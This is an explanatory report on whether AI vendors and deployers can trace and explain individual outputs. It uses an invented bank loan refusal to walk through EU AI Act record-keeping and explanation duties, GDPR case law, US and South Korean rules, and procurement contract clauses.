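# Can AI Vendors Explain Individual Outputs? Traceability and Explainability Duties

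## What does it mean to trace an output, and to explain it?

Laws, technical standards and purchase contracts increasingly demand traceability and explainability from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Traceability is the ability to establish from records which model, data, configuration and inputs led to an output. An explanation is an account of why the system gave this output and not another. Both are easier to achieve in ordinary software, where programmers write rules that other programmers can read. Most current AI systems use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that such networks "aren't built; they're grown". A company can have every record of how such a system reached an output and still be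 unable to explain why the system gave that output.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-assessment system that runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A loan officer enters an application for €20,000 over 60 months, with the applicant's income, debts and credit history. The system returns an estimated 58% chance of full repayment, two sentences about high existing debts, and a recommendation to refuse. The officer refuses the loan on that recommendation, and the applicant asks why.

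The case is invented, but it is close to practice. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI in September 2025, though for many purposes besides lending. According to *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, banks let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. In *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025) found 60 relevant papers on language models from 2020 to 2025. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did nearly the same thing as the imagined bank. They gave three freely downloadable models 21 facts about each borrower, from the records of the US lender LendingClub, and asked for a probability of repayment with a brief explanation.

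Five parties have some part in the applicant's question, and they see different things.

| Party | In the example | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The AI company that trained the language model | The model's internals and training data; the text of requests, if the model runs on its servers |
| Vendor | The firm that built the credit product and sold it to the bank | The product's instructions, settings, tools and tests; not the internals of a model it rents |
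| Deployer | The bank | The applicant's file, the system's output, what the officer did with it |
| Affected person | The applicant | Their own data and the refusal |
| Regulator | A banking or data-protection authority | What it has the legal power to demand, mostly after the event |

The EU AI Act calls the vendor the "provider". It also classifies credit-scoring systems like the bank's as "high-risk", which makes them subject to strict rules.

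No party in the table sees everything. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that no single organisation controls the whole life of a language model, so any record of it has to cross company boundaries. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that trade secrecy and poor communication between firms make this worse. The bank has to answer the applicant but may know less about the model than anyone else in the chain.

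### What goes into an output

One can write the system's output *y* as a function of four things:

*y* = *f*(*w*, *c*, *x*, *r*)

Here *w* stands for the trained weights, *c* for the configuration, *x* for the input and *r* for randomness.

The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns one piece of text into the next. Training sets them by giving the network a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) with the token that actually follows, and adjusting the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. This is repeated an enormous number of times. The models that AlMarri and colleagues used have roughly seven to nine billion weights each, and their makers trained them on between 8 and 18 trillion tokens. A vendor may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such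 as the bank's old loan files. After that, the weights normally stay the same until someone releases a new version, and processing the applicant's file doesn't change them.

Configuration is everything the vendor or deployer sets besides the weights. Its most visible part is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every application, such as "treat monthly debts above 40% of income as high risk". Configuration also includes the sampling settings, the tools the model may use, the sources it may search, the filters on its answers and the software versions. If a vendor changes that 40% to 35%, an approval may become a refusal even though the weights are the same.

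Outputs can vary at random because the network computes a probability for every possible next token and the software then picks one, a step called sampling. Suppose that, after processing the application, the network gives "refuse" a probability of 60% and "approve" 40%. If the software always takes the most likely token, every run ends in refusal. If it draws in proportion to the probabilities, about four in ten runs of the identical file end in approval, and chance would be part of any honest explanation of this applicant's result. The chosen token is then added to the text from which the network computes the next one. If the recommendation comes first, the two sentences of reasons therefore continue a text that already contains the word "refuse".

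Many systems also work as agents: the model runs several times, and between runs it can call a tool. The model might fetch a credit report, open the bank statements, do a calculation and then write its recommendation. The software adds each result to the input of the next step. If the model misreads a salary in step two, that wrong figure is still in the input at step five. The loan officer typed in one form, but the final step may have run on forty pages that no human selected. A record of only the form and the final recommendation would not show the error.

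### Five things "why?" can mean

The applicant's question is really several questions:

1. Which version and settings ran?
2. Which parts of the input mattered?
3. Which training shaped the behaviour?
4. Which internal computation produced the output?
5. Was the output right?

The version and settings belong in the log, the automatic record of what the system did on a particular occasion. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar bank, whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and sampling settings were active, and who approved them. In many real deployments, they write, those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. If the bank in the loan case has kept everything in order, it can accurately tell the applicant that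 version 4.2 ran with prompt template 17 on a credit report from 10:42 that morning. The applicant still won't know whether the problem was their income or a missed payment.

The applicant probably wants to hear about their own file. A feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, might rank existing debts first. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output, for example that the system would have recommended approval if monthly repayments had been €150 lower. Whether anyone can identify these factors reliably is a separate question. Even a correct explanation doesn't show where the system's sensitivity to debt came from. It could be the vendor's prompt, the bank's old loan files or something in the trillions of tokens of earlier training data.

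Training-data attribution addresses that gap by estimating which training examples most influenced an output. Suppose the fine-tuning files came largely from a recession in which the bank refused almost every self-employed borrower. An investigator who discovers this has found a plausible source of a general tendency to refuse self-employed applicants, and a good reason to retrain the model. But the discovery doesn't show that the tendency contributed to this refusal, since the applicant might be a salaried nurse.

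Two networks could give the same recommendation on every file tested so far but reach it through different internal computations. One might do something like an affordability calculation, while the other reacts to phrases that happen to correlate with poor borrowers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only reproduces the model's outputs from one whose steps match the steps inside the model. The difference will show when an unusual applicant gets different recommendations from the two networks. Researchers who look for these internal steps hope to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour.

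None of this shows whether the refusal was right. One of Górski's illustrations is an explanation in which the applicant's age, 55, contributed 40% towards the rejection. If that is accurate, it is a good explanation, and the applicant could also use it in court as evidence of age discrimination. Conversely, an experienced underwriter could read the file and show that a refusal complied with the bank's lending policy without knowing anything about the system. "Right" could also mean that the refusal followed the bank's policy, that it was lawful, or that the person would not have repaid. A refused applicant never gets the chance to prove the system wrong about repayment.

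### Tracing, explaining, justifying

Official definitions do not clearly separate tracing an output from explaining it. According to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), the engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, components and tests, while a related technical report extends the term to each element's reason for existing. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) goes further, requiring traceability to show how the system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. On that reading, traceability includes explanation. The narrower reading covers which model, data, configuration and inputs led to the output, and has the advantage that a vendor can tell whether it has complied.

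The terms for explanation are also used inconsistently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, assigns "what happened" to transparency, "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like most researchers in their field, use "interpretability" for the scientific study of how networks work internally, which is closer to NIST's "how". A bank and a vendor could therefore sign a contract that promises interpretability and mean different things by it.

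A justification shows that the output was right or permissible by some standard. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which gives the main factors behind the decision and then shows why the decision was right and just. Górski separates the two more sharply, using philosophers' distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a court to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the activity in the judge's neurons. Górski thinks a bank should give a refused borrower the same.

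That seems right about what the borrower can use, but it would let a bank write an impeccable justification, citing debts and lending policy, for a refusal that the system in fact produced because of the applicant's age. An explanation therefore also needs to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output and does not just sound plausible. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) observes that the supervisor has an interest in whether the stated reason is the real one. Fluent prose from a language model makes a wrong reason more persuasive, and the reasons that AlMarri and colleagues got from their models often did not match the factors that the researchers measured. So the applicant needs both a justification and a faithful explanation, and neither can replace the other. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) takes the same view and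 adds that a person might also need a route to correct or review the result and the name of whoever approved it.

People often confuse an account of how a system works in general, which technical documentation provides, with an account of one case. Górski gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income across all applicants, although credit history was decisive for one person. If that person receives only the general account, they may spend a year trying to raise their income and be refused again.

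### Why the complete arithmetic is not an explanation

One kind of complete answer always exists in principle. A neural network is a mathematical function, so anyone with the weights, the configuration, the input and the random draws can write out every multiplication and addition that led to the refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but they say it is typically not a good explanation.

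A full list of the calculations behind an output is too long for a person to check. A model with eight billion weights uses roughly all of them for each token, so an application and answer totalling 700 tokens require about 5.6 trillion multiplications. Checking one every second would take more than 170,000 years. Reading faster would not help much, because the individual numbers do not stand for anything like "income" or "missed payment". The list also does not distinguish the steps that mattered from those that did not, or show what a slightly different applicant would have received.

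Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, trace the difficulty to compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, though neural networks play it superbly. According to Lillicrap and Kording, the code that trains a network fits on a few pages and is well understood by the people who wrote it, but the finished network can't be summarized in a form a person could follow. They suspected that this might be permanent for networks that deal with a complicated world, since much of what such a network learns is detail that can't be reduced to shorter rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They conjecture that humans can understand the general methods a network learns, given the right explanation, and the field's prospects depend on whether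 they are right.

Access to the weights is still very useful because it permits experiments. An investigator can replay the refusal by running the recorded case again, unchanged or with one element altered, or can change a number inside the network and see whether the recommendation changes. AlMarri and colleagues had downloaded the full weights of all three models, but reading them would not have shown which facts about a borrower mattered. They instead ran each model about 440 times per borrower on varied inputs, for a sample of 250 borrowers.

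Giving the material to the applicant would achieve even less. Górski argues that a borrower who had the source code, weights and training data would still have nothing to act on. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a similar view in a case where a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

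## What does the law require to be recorded and explained?

EU law makes the vendor of an AI system responsible for most of the records and the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) responsible for the explanation. The records go to regulators and to the deployer, such as the bank in the loan case. Under these rules, a refused applicant has no right to see the records and can ask only the bank for an explanation.

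Most of these duties come from the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Much like older EU laws on lifts or medical devices, it requires the vendor to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The Act's strict rules apply to the loan system because Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. That entry doesn't cover a tool that scores only companies.

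The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and moved many of its dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, from which one can draw up the chain of duties for a credit-scoring system:

| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, Annex IV | Vendor | Regulators and outside assessors | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
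| 12 | Vendor | No one by name; it is a design requirement | A system that can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Vendor | Deployer | Instructions for use, with help in interpreting outputs | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | Vendor | Regulators | Keeping the documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| 19, 26 | Vendor and deployer, each for the logs it controls | No one by name | Keeping logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
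| 21 | Vendor | Regulators | Documents and logs on reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Vendor | Regulators | Reporting and investigating serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| 74 | Vendor | Regulators | Access to documentation, data sets and sometimes source code | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

For high-risk systems inside regulated products such as lifts or toys, the later date is 2 August 2028. The August 2026 dates may have little effect before December 2027, because the EU also delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

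### Documentation, logs and instructions

Under Article 11 the vendor must write the technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For the loan system, the vendor would have to describe its general logic, what the designers optimised it for and why they made their main choices. The documentation must also cover where the training data came from, how the vendor selected and cleaned it, and any pre-trained model from another company. It must include software versions, signed and dated test reports, and later changes to the system.

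A regulator could learn from this file that the vendor had fine-tuned a rented language model on old loan files from a recession. The file describes the system in general, so it would contain nothing about the refused applicant. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended that option to "small mid-caps", which could easily include a specialist credit vendor. These companies have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

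Article 12, which covers individual cases, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help the vendor monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation, but the article does not list answering an affected person as a purpose.

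The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for credit scoring, hiring or any other use in Annex III.

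Article 12 does not settle whether a credit system must log its inputs and outputs. A vendor could argue that a time, an application number and any error codes are enough. A supervisor could reply that nobody can monitor lending recommendations without the inputs and outputs, and this argument seems stronger. A draft technical standard on logging is supposed to fill in the detail. Even the list for biometric systems leaves out the model version and settings, which someone investigating the refused loan would want first.

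Article 13 governs what the vendor tells the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the vendor must supply instructions. The instructions must describe, among other things, the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a vendor whose product has no such ability might have nothing to describe here.

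The general duty to make outputs interpretable still applies to that vendor, but interpreting an output requires less information than explaining it. The loan officer could learn from good instructions that 58% means the estimated chance of full repayment, and that the estimates are less accurate for self-employed people. That is enough to use the number sensibly, but not to know why this applicant got 58% and a neighbour with similar debts got 71%.

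### How long the records last, and who can inspect them

The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Logs must be kept for at least six months, unless data-protection law or other rules set a different period. An applicant who complains eight months after a refusal may therefore find that the record of it is gone, even though the design documents still exist. If the refusal comes in the system's ninth year on the market, the vendor has to keep the documentation for only about one more year.

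Banks are a partial exception. A financial institution must keep the logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires, so that law determines how long it keeps them. The exception does not cover software companies that sell to banks. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control, so if the vendor runs the product on its own servers, the bank may still have the recommendation long after the vendor has deleted the record of the prompt and the intermediate steps. A company that only supplies the underlying language model has no duty under Articles 19 and 26 to keep logs, and its obligations to the vendor depend largely on their contract.

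Regulators have much better access than applicants do. If a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the vendor must give it everything necessary to show that the system meets the requirements, along with any logs the vendor controls. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where it needs that access for its tasks. The authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. For a system that a bank uses in lending, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

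Article 74 does not mention the trained weights, although another part of the Act gives outside assessors access to a trained model "including its relevant parameters", also as a last resort. An authority that wants to rerun the refused application needs a working copy of the model, and Article 74 gives it a clearer right to the documentation than to the model itself. The omission may not matter much, because supervisors have further powers under general product-safety law.

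The 2026 amendment also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can order companies to give access to their systems, provide "explanations relating to" them, and retain data. A company that refuses an information request or an inspection ordered by formal decision risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. A small credit vendor that rents its model from someone else would remain under the national supervisor. If that supervisor can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

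Article 73 comes closest to requiring the vendor to find out why something went wrong. It covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of refusing people because of their age could fall into the last group. The vendor must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the vendor learns of the incident, or ten days for a death. The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

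The vendor must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is sensible because a vendor can overwrite software in minutes. "Reasonable likelihood" is a low bar for causation, so the vendor can satisfy the reporting duty by showing that the system probably produced the discriminatory refusals, even if it does not know which internal computation was responsible. The Commission consulted on draft guidance for these reports in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted in its account of the amendment that the final version was still missing.

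### What the bank owes the applicant

Article 86 is the only part of this chain that benefits the applicant directly. Under the text reproduced by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk in *Article 86*, an affected person can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not extend to systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure.

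The European Parliament added the right to an explanation late in the negotiations. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained it, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner's (2025) legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*. Negotiators had disagreed over whether the Act should stay purely a product-safety law or also give individuals strong rights. That history helps explain why the record-keeping rules fit the right to an explanation so badly.

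Article 86 requires the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the model's internal computation or its training. To describe the system's role, the bank could say that the system produced an estimate and a recommendation, which the officer followed. The main elements could be the applicant's debts and the bank's affordability limit. Wendehorst and Dorffner note, however, that according to the Act's introductory text, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who suspects age discrimination can't do much with a reference to existing debts. This purpose is therefore a good argument for requiring the bank to disclose the factors that actually affected the recommendation, though Article 86 does not explicitly require this.

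Lawyers also disagree about which systems Article 86 covers. Article 6 removes a system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The prevailing view, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, is that this exemption also limits Article 86, since an exempt system is no longer high-risk. The objection is that a deployer could then escape any request by claiming to have used the system only for preparatory work. Wendehorst and Dorffner would accept the exemption when it applies to the product as the vendor supplies it, but not when a deployer merely says that it used a high-risk product in a harmless way.

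A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it performs profiling, which roughly means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The loan system estimates an applicant's reliability from their finances, so its vendor could hardly use the exemption.

### Is the right to an explanation already in force?

Refused applicants have apparently been able to demand an explanation since 2 August 2026, but nobody has to keep the records it would be based on until December 2027, an odd result that seems to come from the 2026 amendment.

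According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament and the Council adopted the change in June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states in its recitals that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

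The argument that the right is in effect is that the delay does not cover Article 86. The new text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the delay the same way. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date, while the same site's *Article 12* gives the later ones for logging. Supporters of this reading can add that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists whether or not the product requirements apply yet.

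But Section 1 of Chapter III contains Article 6, the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the classification rules moved to December 2027 along with the duties, though it does not discuss how this affects Article 86. If no credit system is legally high-risk before then, no credit decision can rest on the output of a high-risk system until that date. The majority view that Wendehorst and Dorffner report supports this reading, because it takes the meaning of "high-risk" in Article 86 from Article 6. However, they were writing before the amendment and addressing a different problem. The legislators also exempted only one paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, the one that obliges the Commission to write guidelines, which suggests that they meant to delay the classification itself.

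The grace period for existing systems in Article 111 may be a bigger obstacle. The amendment moved its cut-off to the new dates, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's overview also shows. In the version Osborne Clarke prints, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the cut-off only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. The Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. Read literally, the grace period therefore covers every credit system in use today, since all of them came into service before 2 December 2027, and it covers the bank's duty to explain as well as the vendor's duty to document.

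Article 86 probably applies formally today but binds almost nobody until December 2027. Even after that, a bank could go on using an unchanged 2026 system without owing an explanation under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030. A court could decide otherwise, because the grace period is presumably meant to spare companies from redesigning old products, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. Judges also dislike interpretations that leave a provision with no effect, but a delay of 16 months does not make a right meaningless, and the literal wording is hard to get around.

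If a court did find that the right already applies, applicants would have trouble using it. The EU delayed Article 26, which contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in their case, so applicants might not know there was anything to ask about. A bank would have to answer a request from its own files and whatever its contract with the vendor provides.

### What data-protection law already requires

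The applicant can rely on an older right that is fully in force. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a phone company.

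The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In a final decision, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. When the customer tried to enforce the decision, the enforcing court did not know what the firm had to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

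The Court held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Providing only the algorithm would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that the firm could instead tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the loan applicant might learn that the system would have recommended approval if their existing debts had been €4,000 lower.

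The word "actually" means that the judgment in effect requires a faithful explanation. A plausible story about debts is not enough if the system reacted to something else. The Court did not specify how a company should obtain a faithful explanation from a neural network. It said that the counterfactual "could" be appropriate, so companies have some choice of method, but their explanation must be true.

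The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, a gap that Article 86 should eventually narrow. Organisations long argued that they fell outside the rule if a human signed off on the result. In late 2023 the Court limited that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. As Wendehorst and Dorffner summarise the ruling, producing a score automatically already counts as an automated decision if another company's choice depends decisively on that score. The GDPR right would probably still apply to the bank whose loan officer refused on the system's recommendation. It might not apply if the officer had examined every file properly and sometimes overruled the system. On Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading, Article 86 would still apply in that case, because it covers any use of an output that can materially influence the decision.

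Consumers also have rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, a consumer can ask a person at the lender to explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and can request a review of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may be only a fallback for ordinary consumer loans.

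### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a vendor cannot refuse to explain its scoring method merely by objecting that an honest account would help its competitors. Trade secrets remain protected, but a company that considers the information protected must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

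This procedure suits information that exists but that someone wants to keep secret. If the bank's system subtracts points for living in certain postcodes, a judge can read the rule in private, decide that the applicant needs to know about it, and keep the exact points confidential. With a language model, the parties may have no such rule to show the judge. The vendor could privately disclose all eight billion of the model's weights, but they would not help the judge determine whether the postcode affected the decision.

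The procedure also depends on the organisation facing the applicant being able to get the information. The GDPR places the duty on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. In the Austrian case this was the credit-assessment firm, which knew its own method. A bank that runs a bought system is also a controller, but it may have to ask a vendor, which then has to ask a model maker. The AI Act gives authorities a way to obtain information from the vendor and the model maker, and requires them to respect trade secrets in what they obtain. Article 86 gives the applicant no comparable claim against the vendor.

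### How the United States, South Korea and EU product liability differ

US credit law is much older, and its requirement is simpler. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can request these. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to do this. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score.

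These duties apply regardless of whether the lender used AI, a human made the final decision, or anyone has classified the system as high-risk. They also cover business credit, with somewhat different notice rules. Lenders must also keep consumer applications, and the recorded information used to evaluate them, for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for the rule, said a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. A later administration can withdraw such a circular, but the Act itself requires specific reasons.

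However, the commentary does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires a fuller account of how the data were used, but the American applicant gets a short, usable answer without having to establish that the decision was automated. In both jurisdictions, a lender that uses a neural network has the same difficulty determining which factors were actually the principal ones.

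South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires explanations of "high-impact" AI only "to the extent technically feasible". This category includes systems for loan screening and hiring. Companies that provide such systems must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. They must also keep documents that show what they did. Under another provision, affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

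That qualification is arguably honest, since companies will supply something that only sounds like an explanation if the law demands one that nobody can obtain. But it also means that the duty shrinks as the system becomes harder to explain. A lender with a simple points table has to explain everything, while a lender with an opaque network can say that current technology doesn't allow it. The effect of the duty depends largely on whether regulators ask what was feasible for the chosen system or what would have been feasible with a more transparent one. Only the second test gives a company any reason to choose the transparent system. The sanctions are mild for now, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and a government promise not to impose them for at least the first year.

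The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead weakens a manufacturer's defense when evidence is missing. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

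If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, even after disclosure, the Directive requires the claimant to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Someone injured by a medical AI system, for example, would not have to find the faulty computation among billions of weights. In practice, the company that built an inexplicable system bears the consequences of not being able to explain it.

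The loan applicant cannot claim compensation under the Directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and a refused loan is a purely economic loss. In claims the Directive does cover, a court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required means of logging its operation. The AI Act will not require such logging for the high-risk uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Until then, building one of these systems without logs does not breach Article 12, so it does not trigger the presumption on that ground. A vendor that never recorded anything also has little to disclose.

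## What do vendors owe their customers, and model makers owe vendors?

The bank has to explain a refused loan, but the law requires the vendor to give it little more than instructions for use. Whether the vendor must help with one applicant's case depends on the purchase contract. Template clauses published by lawyers differ on whether the vendor must explain a single output at all. Most vendors also build on another company's language model, so they can pass on only what that company tells them about it.

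### The European Commission's clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that public bodies can attach to a contract. The Commission calls them a working document, and their use is voluntary. A private bank could also use them, and Wall writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that they are quickly becoming a source of best practice for private companies.

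Article 14 of the template covers individual decisions. It obliges the vendor to help the buyer give affected people the explanation required by Article 86 of the AI Act, and its wording is almost the same as that article's. It also goes much further, requiring the vendor to provide all the technical and other information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, and to let affected people verify this. The buyer may pass that information on to them as far as necessary, so a vendor that signed the clause would find it hard to claim confidentiality later.

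A final paragraph lists what this includes: the source code, the technical specifications, the data sets and how the vendor obtained and edited them, the development process, the reasons for choosing the model and its parameters, and performance information. Most of these items concern how the vendor built the system. The bank would get the old loan files used for fine-tuning, but the list omits the log of this application, the system prompt and the trained weights. The broader phrase "all the technical and other information required" probably covers the log and the prompt, though a careful buyer would name them.

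The template's other clauses on logs are stronger. The vendor must keep the logs it controls for the whole contract, whereas the AI Act requires at least six months. It must also hand them over when the contract ends. The buyer can audit the vendor once a year and interview its staff. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the vendor can't charge extra for the work these clauses create, so it has to guess in advance how many explanations the buyer will want.

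But every paragraph of Article 14 is optional. A buyer that leaves the article out is still entitled to a system whose output it can interpret, which is a much weaker right.

### How the "key factors" disappeared

*Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (Naves, 2023) traces the EU clauses to purchasing conditions that the City of Amsterdam developed in 2018. Those conditions were more specific than the EU clauses about what an explanation had to contain. According to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the vendor of any relevant product had to indicate the leading factors behind a result and the changes to the input that would produce a different one. The city could demand source code only for an audit or where an explanation required it.

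Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, carried this minimum into the first EU drafts. The spring 2023 draft, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence*, made it optional. The September version of the *Proposal* (2023) made it compulsory for high-risk systems and left only the list with the source code and data sets optional. The 2025 text dropped the minimum and made the whole article optional.

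This is a real loss for the refused applicant. Under the September 2023 clause, the vendor would have owed the bank the key factors behind the refusal and a counterfactual of the kind the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Under the 2025 clause, the bank could receive the source code and thousands of old loan files without getting either. The bank could argue that nobody can explain an output without the key factors, but that argument might fail.

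The change probably came from aligning the clauses with the final AI Act, since Article 86 does not mention key factors either. It is also defensible, because a vendor that can't reliably identify the key factors may just make confident guesses if it has to name them. But it would have been better to require the vendor to say how it had tested its answer than to remove the requirement.

The 2025 edition also has a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. According to Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*, this version makes the vendor's duty to explain individual decisions mandatory and access to source code optional. A public body therefore gets an explanation clause by default when it buys a less risky system, but has to add one when it buys a high-risk system. Wall notes that the lighter version is meant partly for systems that require explanations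 of individual decisions. This explains why it includes the clause, but not why the high-risk version makes the clause optional.

### The Society for Computers & Law's clauses

The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), written by a group of mostly British technology lawyers, sets out its clauses in two columns. The "pro-supplier" column is written for an off-the-shelf product and the "pro-customer" column for a customised one. The drafters admit that these labels are artificial, since a customer may have a strong negotiating position for either kind of product.

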